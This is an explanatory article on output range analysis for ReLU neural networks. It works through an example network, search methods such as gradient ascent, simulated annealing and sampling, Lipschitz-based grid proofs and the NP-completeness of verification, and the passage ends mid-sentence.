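# Output range estimation for neural networks: why a network's maximum and minimum outputs are hard to verify, and why safety-critical systems need them

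## What it means to bound a trained network's output

Output range estimation, or output range analysis, is the problem of finding the largest and smallest values a trained neural network can produce over a given set of inputs. It is part of neural network verification, in which researchers try to prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in a region, rather than checking only a sample as in ordinary testing.

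Such limits matter mainly because a network's output can have physical effects, as when it steers a car, sets a throttle or directs a pilot to turn. Engineers build the equipment that receives these outputs for an expected range of numbers, and a single input that produces a command outside that range can cause harm. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a command that locks a robotic arm and one that drives a throttle beyond its rated limits. Engineers can also monitor commands while the system runs, but this takes computing time and may leave no graceful way to recover, so Dutta and colleagues want to find such errors at the design stage.

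### The network and its input set

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a layer as multiplying the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adding a constant (the bias) to each result, and applying a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such unit together with its weights and bias. The layers before the output are hidden layers, and the output layer usually has no ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit example data. Range estimation starts after training, with the weights and biases fixed.

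The input set contains the inputs for which we want to bound the network's output. Often it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, such as a speed between 0 and 40 metres per second. More generally, it is a polyhedron, the set of points x that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. For an image classifier, a common choice is every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount in each pixel, which is again a box.

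A network with one input and four hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x−1) + 3 ReLU(x−2) − 4 ReLU(x−3), for x from 0 to 4.

Its values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0. This is the example network.

### The range problem

Dutta and colleagues define the range problem as follows. Given a network F with a single output, an input set P and a tolerance δ > 0, find an interval [l, u] such that

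- l ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every x in P;
- the true maximum of F over P is at least u − δ, and the true minimum is at most l + δ.

Without the tolerance condition, an interval from minus a billion to plus a billion would be a correct answer for most networks. Dutta and colleagues also assume that P is closed and bounded. Since F is continuous, it then attains a maximum and a minimum on P.

The output range of the example network is [0, 2], as the next part shows. With δ = 0.1, the interval [−0.05, 2.08] is acceptable. The interval [0, 1.9] is wrong because it excludes f(3) = 2, and [−1, 4] contains every output but is too wide.

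One of Dutta and colleagues' results shows how much the tolerance matters. They trained a network with three inputs and 500 hidden neurons to control a simulated physical system. With δ set to 0.001, their tool, Sherlock, computed the range [−2.68772, 3.00263] for the control signal over a box of states. If the actuator in such a system can take commands up to 3.1, the network will never exceed that limit on those states. If the limit is 3, the network does exceed it somewhere in the box, because the true maximum is at least 3.00163. An upper bound of 5 would not have shown whether the network exceeds either limit.

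Other papers define the problem slightly differently. Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, seek the exact minimum and maximum and inputs that attain them. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, compute an interval guaranteed to contain the range, and accept a wider interval to shorten the computation.

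### Activation regions

A ReLU neuron is on when the number going into it is positive, and off otherwise. An activation region is a set of inputs that all switch the same neurons on. Within one region each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network collapses to a single linear formula (with a constant term). The four neurons of the example network switch on at 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives these pieces:

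| Inputs | Neurons on | f(x) | Values at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | x | 0 and 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1, 2 | 2 − x | 1 and 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2x − 4 | 0 and 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 − 2x | 2 and 0 |

The point x = 0, where all four neurons are off, is its own region under the strict definition in Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, but this makes no difference here.

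A linear function on an interval takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. The five values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore prove that the maximum is 2, at x = 3, and that the minimum is 0. The output also has a lower peak at x = 1, where a small step in either direction reduces it.

The same reasoning works in principle for every ReLU network. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that activation regions are always convex. Linear inequalities describe each region, so standard linear programming software can find the highest output in any one of them, but there can be a huge number of regions. For one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, with the weights in general position, the count over the whole input space is C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n), where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Four neurons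 and one input give 5 regions, out of 16 possible on/off combinations. Fifty neurons and ten inputs give about 13 billion. Hanin and Rolnick's main result is that deep networks with random weights have on average far fewer regions than their depth would allow, but their bound still grows roughly like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs.

(Many papers speak of "linear regions" instead. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of that term in use, no two of them equivalent.)

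### Why test accuracy is silent about extremes

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test data, the share of held-out examples that it gets right. A perfect score is compatible with any maximum at all. Suppose the test inputs for the example network are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and add three neurons to it:

g(x) = f(x) + 2000 ReLU(x−1.5) − 4000 ReLU(x−1.55) + 2000 ReLU(x−1.6).

The new terms cancel everywhere except between 1.5 and 1.6, where they form a spike of height 100. So g agrees with f at every test point and has the same accuracy, yet g(1.55) = 100.45. Adding test points does not solve the problem, because any finite set of points leaves gaps in a continuous range of inputs, and a narrower spike can fit into any gap. Training would rarely produce such a tidy spike, but ruling one out requires examining the weights.

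Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a less contrived example. A network with two inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons has outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79 at the points (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger of the two inputs, but this pattern does not hold for all inputs. The hidden neurons feed the output with positive weights of 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97, and the output bias is 0.07. Since a ReLU is never negative, the network's output is at least 0.07 for every input. At (−5, −5), the output is 0.07, while the larger input is −5.

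A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, because each has a limited number of digits, but there can be far too many to test one by one. In one of Dutta and colleagues' experiments, 50 pixels of an image could vary, and with 256 grey levels per pixel this makes about 10¹²⁰ possible images. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

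A more serious objection is that the worst case may be the wrong thing to measure. In *PRBench*, a benchmark for training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a classifier stays correct under random disturbances. They argue that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) add in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that a verdict of "unsafe" doesn't show how many inputs violate the safety property. In their two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate it, but a single violation would have produced the same verdict.

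A failure rate is probably more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for choosing between two flawed networks. But it depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, and small rates are hard to establish. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) notes that random sampling needs an intractable number of samples to give guarantees about rare events. Webb, Rainforth and Teh developed a sampler for rare violations in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), and they acknowledge that when it finds none, the result is a statistical estimate. A failure rate also doesn't give the size of the worst command, which an engineer needs to know if one such command can break the machine.

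### Inner estimates, outer bounds and what a method guarantees

Evaluating a network at several inputs gives an inner estimate, the interval from the smallest observed output to the largest. For the example network, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give [0, 1]. An inner estimate always lies inside the output range, and each endpoint has a witness, an input that produces that value. If the input set is a box, the network also reaches every value between the endpoints, because it is continuous.

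An outer bound is an interval proved to contain the output range. Dropping the two negative terms of the example network shows that f(x) ≤ 4 + 3·2 = 10 on its input set, and dropping the positive ones shows that f(x) ≥ −2·3 − 4·1 = −10. So [−10, 10] is an outer bound, though a poor one. Together with the inner estimate, it places the true maximum between 1 and 10. Further search can only raise the 1, and a more careful proof can only lower the 10. Once the two numbers are within δ of each other, the range problem is solved for the maximum.

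Suppose outputs above 5 are forbidden. The inner estimate [0, 1] contains no forbidden value, but the search may have missed one. The outer bound contains forbidden values, but perhaps only because it is loose. *UR4NNV* (2024), a verification method for ReLU networks, addresses this "unknown" outcome by growing a set of outputs that the network certainly reaches. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) also describes using such sets, for control systems, to show how tight an outer bound is and to prove a violation if one of them touches the forbidden zone.

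A method is sound if it never declares a false bound or property to hold, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes-or-no answer. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a complete verifier as one that confirms every true property, and points out that a search for counterexamples qualifies if it reports "true" whenever it finds none. The search confirms every true property because true properties have no counterexamples, but it also confirms false properties whose counterexamples it misses. Methods that are both sound and complete are the valuable ones, but they require a lot of computation.

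Soundness also depends on which function the proof covers. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses rounded numbers, so even the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues prove that a correct bound for the exact network can fail for the deployed one.

### From yes-or-no questions to a range, and back

Much verification software checks whether any input x in P has F(x) > τ, rather than computing the output range. If the answer is "yes", the software returns such an input, called a witness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a statement about all inputs holds exactly when no counterexample exists, so a "no" proves that F(x) ≤ τ for every x in P.

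Repeated threshold questions can find the maximum by bisection. For the example network, the maximum lies between 1 and 10, so the first question uses the midpoint, τ = 5.5. The answer is no, so the maximum is at most 5.5. The answer is also no at the next two midpoints, 3.25 and 2.125. At τ = 1.5625 the answer is yes, perhaps with the witness x = 2.9, where the output is 1.8. After these four questions, the maximum lies between 1.8 and 2.125. Each answer at least halves the gap, so shrinking a gap of width W to δ takes at most log₂(W/δ) questions, rounded up. Going from 9 to 0.01 takes at most ten. Dutta and colleagues used this scheme to compute ranges with Reluplex, a solver that answers only threshold questions, so that they could compare it with their own tool. The scheme needs a definite answer to each question, and an "unknown" can stall it.

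Conversely, knowing the maximum is enough to tell whether the output can exceed any given threshold. Bunel and colleagues use the minimum in the same way, rewriting each property as a question about the sign of a minimum. In their small example, the output is y = −ReLU(x₁+x₂) − ReLU(−x₁−x₂), both inputs run from −2 to 2, and the property to prove is y > −5. This is the same as proving that the minimum of y + 5 is positive. The smallest value of y is −4, so the minimum of y + 5 is 1, and the property holds by a margin of 1.

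Output ranges can also be computed for a classifier, which has one output, or score, per class and picks the class with the highest score. Dutta and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 5, let a block of 5 × 10 pixels vary, and computed the range of each of the ten scores. The score for "5" stayed within [9.62, 13.4] and no other score rose above 5.71, so the network classifies every image in the set as a 5, by a margin of at least 3.91.

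Separate ranges were enough there because they do not overlap, but when ranges overlap, they may not show which score is higher. For example, take two scores, x + 1 and x, for x from 0 to 10. Their ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap almost completely, yet the first score is always higher by exactly 1. (Dutta and colleagues present overlap as an exact test of whether a label is possible, but here the label with score x passes the test and never wins.) To prove that one class always beats another, we need to bound the difference between their scores. Class j beats class k on all of P exactly when the maximum of F_k(x) − F_j(x) over P is below zero. That difference is itself the output of a ReLU network, made by adding a final layer to the original that gives F_k the weight 1 and F_j the weight −1. Szász and colleagues add one such layer that computes the differences for all the classes together.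 For a classifier of ten digits, proving that "5" always wins then means bounding nine differences, one for each other digit.

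## What gradient ascent, sampling and simulated annealing can find

Anyone who can run a network can look for its largest output by trying inputs and keeping the best result. Search methods differ in how they choose the next input, and good ones often find a dangerous output within a second. However, they return only an inner estimate of the output range, so the true maximum could still be higher.

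### Black boxes and gradients

Rojas and colleagues base their search method on the claim that a deep network gives only "point information", meaning that we can evaluate it at an input but can't learn the slope there. That would rule out the usual optimisation methods. But people use "black box" in three senses, and the gradient can't be computed directly only in the first, where the weights are secret. For example, a company may offer a network as an online service that lets outsiders only submit inputs and read outputs. In the second sense, people have every weight but can't tell from millions of numbers how the network will behave. In the third, a program ignores the weights on purpose so that it works with any architecture, as Rojas and colleagues' program does.

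The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. Given the weights, backpropagation computes it with a few times the computation of one evaluation. Training software uses the same algorithm to adjust weights, and Rojas and colleagues trained their own test networks with Adam, an optimiser that relies on it. In a ReLU network the calculation is simple, because a neuron that is on passes the slope through and a neuron that is off blocks it. At x = 2.4, the first three neurons of the example network are on, so the slope is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The gradient is exact except at the kinks, where a neuron switches on or off, and these take up no volume in the input set.

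Without the weights, we can estimate the gradient by moving each input a little and dividing the change in output by the size of the move. This takes one extra evaluation per input, or 784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. If the move stays inside one activation region, the estimate is exact apart from rounding, because the network is linear there. If the move crosses a kink, the estimate can be very wrong. The example network outputs 0.95 at both x = 0.95 and x = 1.05, so moving from one to the other gives an estimated slope of 0, although the slope is 1 before the kink and −1 after it.

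Even an exact gradient describes only one activation region, so missing gradients are not the main difficulty. Outside the spike between 1.5 and 1.6, the spiked network g from the previous section has the same gradient as the example network, so gradients computed at those inputs give no information about the spike.

### Gradient ascent and restarts

Gradient ascent starts at some input, takes a small step in the direction that increases the output fastest, and repeats. If a step leaves the input set, the program moves the input back to the nearest point in the set. Verification papers usually call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, because they minimise.

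On the example network, gradient ascent that starts between 0 and 2 stops at the lower peak, x = 1, where the output is 1. An ascent that starts between 2 and 4 reaches the true maximum of 2 at x = 3.

Kinks also cause problems for gradient ascent. With a step size of 0.1, an ascent at x = 0.95 moves to 1.05, then back to 0.95, and keeps alternating between the two unless the program shrinks the step. The software also has to pick a slope at each kink, and it commonly treats a ReLU whose input is exactly zero as off. All four neurons then count as off at x = 0, so the computed slope is 0 and an ascent starting there never moves, even though the output rises immediately to the right. An ascent also can't move from inside a flat region. The network ReLU(x − 3) outputs zero for every x from 0 to 3, so on inputs from 0 to 4, an ascent is stuck at three quarters of its possible starting points.

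*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes local searches that use the regions, including one that solves a linear program to find the best point in the current region, then moves slightly past the region's edge into the next one. This avoids many small steps, but the search can still get stuck at a peak lower than the maximum. Starting from x = 0.5 on the example network, the best point in both the first and second regions is x = 1, so the search stops there.

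The usual remedy is to restart from random inputs. Half of all starting points on the example network lead to the higher peak, so ten random starts all miss it with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. With more inputs the odds can get much worse. Consider a network with d inputs that adds up d copies of the example network, one for each input. Its maximum is 2d, and it has 2^d local peaks. Each input climbs independently, so an ascent finds the highest peak only if every input happens to start above 2. The chance is 1 in 32 for five inputs and about 1 in 10¹⁵ for fifty. With fifty inputs, a typical ascent ends near 75, when the maximum is 100. (Someone who looked at the weights could solve this network in a minute, one input at a time.)

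Local ascent is still useful within a larger procedure. Sherlock, a tool from Dutta and colleagues, uses it to raise the inner estimate quickly and uses a solver for the proof.

### Simulated annealing on a box

An ascent can't leave a lower peak because it never accepts a worse input. Simulated annealing sometimes does. The method takes its name from the slow cooling of metal, and a "temperature" controls how readily it accepts a loss. Rojas and colleagues adapt it to box-shaped input sets. They describe the search for a minimum, and run the same search on −F to find a maximum:

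1. Choose a random input x in the box and a high temperature T.
2. Propose a new input y by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to x.
3. If a coordinate of y falls outside the box, reflect it back in. With limits 0 and 4, a proposal of 4.3 becomes 3.7, and −0.5 becomes 0.5.
4. If F(y) is lower than F(x), move to y. Otherwise move to y with probability exp(−(F(y) − F(x))/T), and stay at x if the move fails.
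5. After N proposals, lower T and go back to step 2. When T reaches a preset minimum, return the lowest output seen so far.

The reflection keeps the proposals symmetric, which means a move from x to y is as likely to be proposed as the move back. The theory depends on this symmetry. The reflection also stops the search from clustering at the edges.

Suppose the search for the example network's maximum is at the lower peak, x = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The search can leave through the valley at x = 2, where the output is lower by 1. The rule accepts a move from the peak to the bottom of the valley with probability 37% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.1. The search can also jump over the valley to an input between 2.5 and 3.5, where the output is above 1 and the rule always accepts the move, but only about one proposal in 740 lands there.

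Rojas and colleagues set out to find an interval that contains every output, but their algorithm returns an inner estimate, which runs from the lowest to the highest output found during the search. This interval contains every output only if the search reached both the network's minimum and its maximum.

### Does the search converge?

At any fixed temperature, simulated annealing has an equilibrium distribution, the long-run share of time it would spend in each part of the box. At low temperatures, this distribution concentrates around the minima. According to the paper's convergence theorem, if the i-th temperature is T₀rⁱ, for a fixed factor r below 1, the distribution of the search's position gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium distribution for the current temperature. The stated corollary is that the output at the current position converges in probability to the minimum.

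Geometric cooling, which repeatedly multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor, is much faster than the classical theory allows. Hajek proved the standard result in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), for a finite set of possible inputs. With temperature c/log(1 + t) at step t, the search converges if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one, where depth is how far the search must climb to get out. The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) gives the intuition. At temperature T, a search in a minimum of depth d escapes on each attempt with probability about exp(−d/T), and it is certain to escape eventually only if these probabilities add up to infinity.

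In the example network, if the inputs from 0 to 4 are divided into small steps and the search moves only between neighbours, the trap at x = 1 has depth 1. With logarithmic cooling and c = 1, the escape probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. With geometric cooling, T₀ = 1 and r = 0.9, the probabilities add up to only about 2.3 over an infinite run, so the search can stay trapped forever. But logarithmic cooling takes about 22,000 steps to reach a temperature of 0.1 and 485 million to reach 0.05, whereas geometric cooling takes 22 and 29.

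For continuous inputs, Rojas and colleagues rely on two theorems from Haario and Saksman's *Simulated annealing process in general state space* (1991). Its companion paper, *Weak Convergence of the Simulated Annealing Process in General State Space* (1992), again gives a logarithmic cooling rule. In this rule the temperature also depends on the width of the noise, so halving the width means keeping the temperature four times as high at every step. The 1992 paper already covers boxes with reflecting edges and Gaussian proposals, which Rojas and colleagues count among their own contributions.

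The logarithmic rule is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it does not rule out geometric cooling. The example network, however, is a counterexample to the theorem as Rojas and colleagues state it, at least for noise of fixed width. Take T₀ = 1, r = 0.9 and 1,000 proposals at each temperature. After 200 coolings the temperature is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the equilibrium distribution for the maximum puts more than 99% of its probability within 2 × 10⁻⁹ of x = 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that any of the 200,000 proposals has landed in that interval is below one in a thousand. The distribution of the algorithm's current point is therefore almost entirely different from the equilibrium distribution, and further cooling increases the difference.

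The corollary is better supported, but the reason has little to do with cooling. Wherever the search is in the box, Gaussian noise of fixed width lands in a given neighbourhood of the minimum with probability at least p > 0. The probability that n proposals all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, at any temperature. *Convergence theorems for a class of simulated annealing algorithms on ℝ* (1992) studies annealing with proposals of this kind, whose density never falls below a positive limit. However, plain random sampling has the same guarantee, and p can be so small that the guarantee has no practical value. Rojas and colleagues advise tuning the width of the noise to keep a moderate acceptance rate. If the noise narrows as the temperature falls, p shrinks too and the argument may fail.

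They acknowledge that the classical guarantees apply to logarithmic schedules, and defend geometric cooling as a common compromise that works faster in practice. They give no convergence rates for finite runs, because such rates depend on features of the network's surface that a black-box method can't observe. Robini and Reissman (2011) offer some support in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, which calls logarithmic cooling inefficient for most practical problems and reports a 1992 proof by Catoni that exponential cooling is the better choice when computing time is limited. That proof also covers only finite sets, and it uses schedules matched to the length of the run. Even then, the probability of missing the minimum falls no faster than a power of 1/n after n steps. For the example network, divided into small steps as above,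 this probability falls roughly as 1/n at best, whereas with restarted gradient ascent it halves with every new start.

(The pseudocode cools faster still. Read literally, it multiplies the temperature by r, then r², then r³, so that with r = 0.9 ten coolings leave 0.3% of the starting temperature instead of 35%. This is probably a misprint.)

### Three tests with known formulas

Rojas and colleagues tested the algorithm on three mathematical functions with known minima. They drew noisy samples from each function, trained a residual network (a network whose layers add their input to their output) to fit them, and ran the search on the trained network.

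| Function | Inputs and box | Network | Mean absolute error of the fit | Minimum of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 2, from −4 to 4 | 5 blocks, up to 256 neurons wide | 1.0070 | 0 |
| Drop-Wave | 2, from −5.12 to 5.12 | 7 blocks, up to 512 neurons wide | 0.0221 | −1 |
| Sum of (x² − 1)² over the inputs | 3, from −3 to 3 | 7 blocks, up to 512 neurons wide | 1.4161 | 0, at eight points |

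In the reported experiments, the search reached 0 on the Ackley network and −1 on the Drop-Wave network. On the third network, it converged early towards one of the eight minima.

These are the minima of the formulas, but the search ran on networks that only approximate them. The Ackley function rises to only about 12.5 in the box, and the network's output differs from it by 1.007 on average, so the network's own minimum could easily be 0.8 or −1.5. If it is −1.5, a search that ends at 0 has failed, even though 0 is the formula's minimum. The average may make the fit look worse than it is, because Rojas and colleagues measured the error on inputs from −5 to 5, and 36% of that square lies outside the region that supplied the training data. The Drop-Wave network is much closer to its formula. But the formula has a ring of other minima at about −0.936, only 0.064 above the lowest point, so modest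 errors could still move the network's minimum away from the formula's.

Rojas and colleagues could easily have checked the minimum they found for a two-input network. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points takes a million evaluations and would show the network's minimum quite accurately. They compare their method only with simulated annealing without box limits, which drifted to an output of 131.21 in the Ackley test, and they call that comparison didactic. The tests show that the search reaches low values on networks with two or three inputs, but not whether it does better than random sampling or restarted gradient ascent.

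### Sampling first, then climbing

Other tools spread samples over the whole box and then climb from the best ones. A common test for these tools is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and researchers have written ten safety properties for the family.

Search can be very good at finding violations. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) presents a gradient-free sampling search that found most violations orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify. For the second property, its table lists 36 samples for one network and about 70,000 for another. On the latter network, 4 of the 100 runs found no violation although the other 96 did, so a single run can miss a violation that exists.

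*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) goes further and uses a search to conclude that a safety property holds. The tool takes 20 samples per input, or 100 for ACAS Xu, by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are samples and places one sample in each slice. From the most promising region, it then climbs with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates the surface's curvature from a series of gradients and stays within the input box. The tool passes the estimated extremes to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all be true. If no output within the estimated range breaks the safety property, the tool returns "holds".

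In 50 runs on ACAS Xu, which took 319 seconds in total, the tool returned "holds" 20 times, "violated" 15 times and "unknown" 15 times. Each "violated" comes with a witness that anyone can check. The 20 "holds" verdicts treat an inner estimate as an outer bound, so none of them is a proof. The network g shows how a "holds" verdict can be wrong. Because g has one input, the tool would take 20 samples, one in each slice of width 0.2. The spike fills half of the slice from 1.4 to 1.6, so about half of all runs would miss it, climb to an output of 2 at x = 3, and return "holds" for the property that the output never exceeds 50, even though the true maximum is 100.45.

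Das's tool SobolBox, which came twelfth of thirteen in a 2026 competition, searches more thoroughly. According to its description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it first checks for violations at the points of a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a box evenly. It then refines the best regions using particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate inputs moves around the box, drawn towards the best points found so far, and uses L-BFGS-B for the final local optimisation. It also looks for violations close to the optima it has found. According to the same description, if the tool finds no violation, the computed bounds are under-approximations and the verdict that the property holds is "high-confidence but unsound".

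Several other entrants use search only to find violations. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs projected gradient descent first. If that finds nothing, it tries to prove an outer bound, and it returns "unknown" if the bound is too loose. A failed search therefore takes some time but can't produce a false guarantee.

### What random samples can promise

Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski (2007) explain in *Simulated Annealing* why a random search can't be expected to find the exact maximum. With continuous inputs, the best ones usually form a set of zero volume, such as a few isolated points, and a random search has zero probability of hitting such a set in any finite number of steps. They aim instead for an input whose output is nearly the best, in the sense that the function exceeds that output by more than ε on at most a fraction α of the input set. They prove a weaker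 guarantee, that annealing can find such an input with any chosen level of confidence in a known number of steps, whatever the function. They credit Vidyasagar with a similar guarantee for plain uniform sampling.

The version for uniform sampling with ε = 0 has a short derivation. Suppose the inputs with the highest outputs make up a fraction α of the input set's volume. One random sample misses this top set with probability 1 − α, and n samples all miss it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.001, this probability falls below 0.001 at n = 6,905, so after that many samples we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of the input set has outputs above the highest one found.

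That number depends neither on the network nor on how many inputs it has. But 0.1% of the volume can be a large region. In a box with five inputs, a smaller box with sides a quarter as long takes up about 0.1% of the volume. With 784 inputs, a smaller box takes up the same share when its sides are 99.1% as long as the original's. The guarantee also doesn't limit how high the output can go in the part that remains.

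Conformal prediction uses samples to give a similar guarantee about the next input. If we draw 999 inputs at random from a distribution and record the largest output, the output for a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand. The chance that it exceeds the recorded value is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over all the samples we might have drawn. The verifier NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction for networks and input sets that are too large for its other methods, and Ladner and colleagues note that this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. These may be enough for a system that receives ordinary inputs from a stable source, but they don't cover inputs chosen to cause trouble or changes in conditions after the sampling.

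Extreme-value statistics estimates the maximum itself. It fits a curve to how the highest outputs in a sample thin out towards the top, and extrapolates to the point where they end. This works well on the example network. Near the maximum, the outputs of random inputs are spread evenly, so the gap between the highest observed output and the true maximum is on average as large as the gap between the two highest observed outputs. Adding that second gap to the highest output gives a good estimate of 2. But the extrapolation assumes that the pattern in the sample continues to the very top. If we narrow the spike in g to a width of 0.001 and keep its height, 100 samples miss it 97.5% of the time. The fitted curve then ends near 2, and the estimate looks precise even though the sample missed the spike.

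### When a grid becomes a proof

In all of these cases, the samples alone don't bound the output at the inputs between them, but a Lipschitz constant can provide that bound. If the output changes by at most L per unit change of input and equals v at one point, then it is at most v + Ls at every point within distance s. So if every input is within distance s of a sample, the highest sampled output plus Ls is an upper bound on the network's maximum output.

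The steepest slope of the example network is 2, so L = 2. For an error of at most 0.1, every input must lie within 0.05 of a sample, and the 40 points 0.05, 0.15, …, 3.95 achieve this. The highest output among them is 1.9, at x = 2.95 and x = 3.05. This proves that the true maximum lies between 1.9 and 2.0. For g, the steepest slope is 2,001, so the same error bound requires 40,020 points.

The number of sample points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the network has a Lipschitz constant of 10 in the maximum norm, so that if no input changes by more than s, the output changes by at most 10s. For an error of at most 0.1, every point in the input box must lie within 0.01 of a sample in each coordinate, which takes 50 points per axis. With five inputs, that is 50⁵, or about 312 million points, which takes about five minutes at a million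 evaluations per second. An image with 784 pixels needs 50⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

The constant must also be proven to bound the slope everywhere. The largest slope found in a sample isn't enough, because the output could be steeper between the sampled points. The weights give a proven bound. In the example network, each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so the output's slope can't exceed 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. But this is five times the true value and would raise the number of points from 40 to 200. The exact constant is hard to compute for large networks.

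A program can use fewer evaluations than an even grid requires by skipping points where the output cannot exceed the highest value found so far. Suppose it has found that the example network reaches 1.9, and it then evaluates x = 0.5, where the output is 0.5. Because the slope is at most 2, the output can rise by at most 1.4 within 0.7 of that point, so the program can skip every other point from 0 to 1.2. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use Lipschitz continuity to compute provable lower and upper bounds on a network's output. When large parts of the surface lie close to the maximum, a program can skip very little, and the number of evaluations again grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

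## What complexity theory proves about the exact maximum

The time needed to list activation regions or evaluate a grid of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every ReLU network.

### Short witnesses and long proofs

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, the size is the number of digits needed to write down the network's weights, the input set and the threshold. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP,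 and NP-complete if it is also in NP. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, despite decades of work in areas such as scheduling and circuit design. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, and the results below depend on that assumption or a stronger one.

The threshold question, whether any input in the input set gives an output above τ, is NP-complete, so a "yes" answer is much easier to check than a "no". Evaluating f(2.9) = 1.8 is enough to show that the example network can exceed 1.5. A proof that it never exceeds 2.5 has to cover every input, for example by checking each of the four linear pieces, and a larger network can have exponentially many pieces. Some safe bounds have short proofs, but nobody knows a form of short proof that works for all of them. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a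 short certificate, and most researchers doubt that as well.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces the solver of that name and a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identifies and repairs a gap in each half of that proof, leaving its conclusion unchanged.

One gap was that Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate without showing that its real numbers are short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per neuron. Given the pattern, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern breaks the threshold. For the example network and τ = 1.5, the pattern "on, on, on, off" is such a certificate, because the output reaches 2 in that region.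 Sälzer and Lange's extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also shows that whenever a violating input exists, there is one with short numbers, so the original certificate works too.

The proof of hardness also had a gap. Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and clauses that each join three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable x becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation becomes 1 − x. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. This equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these values equals the number of clauses only when every clause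 is true.

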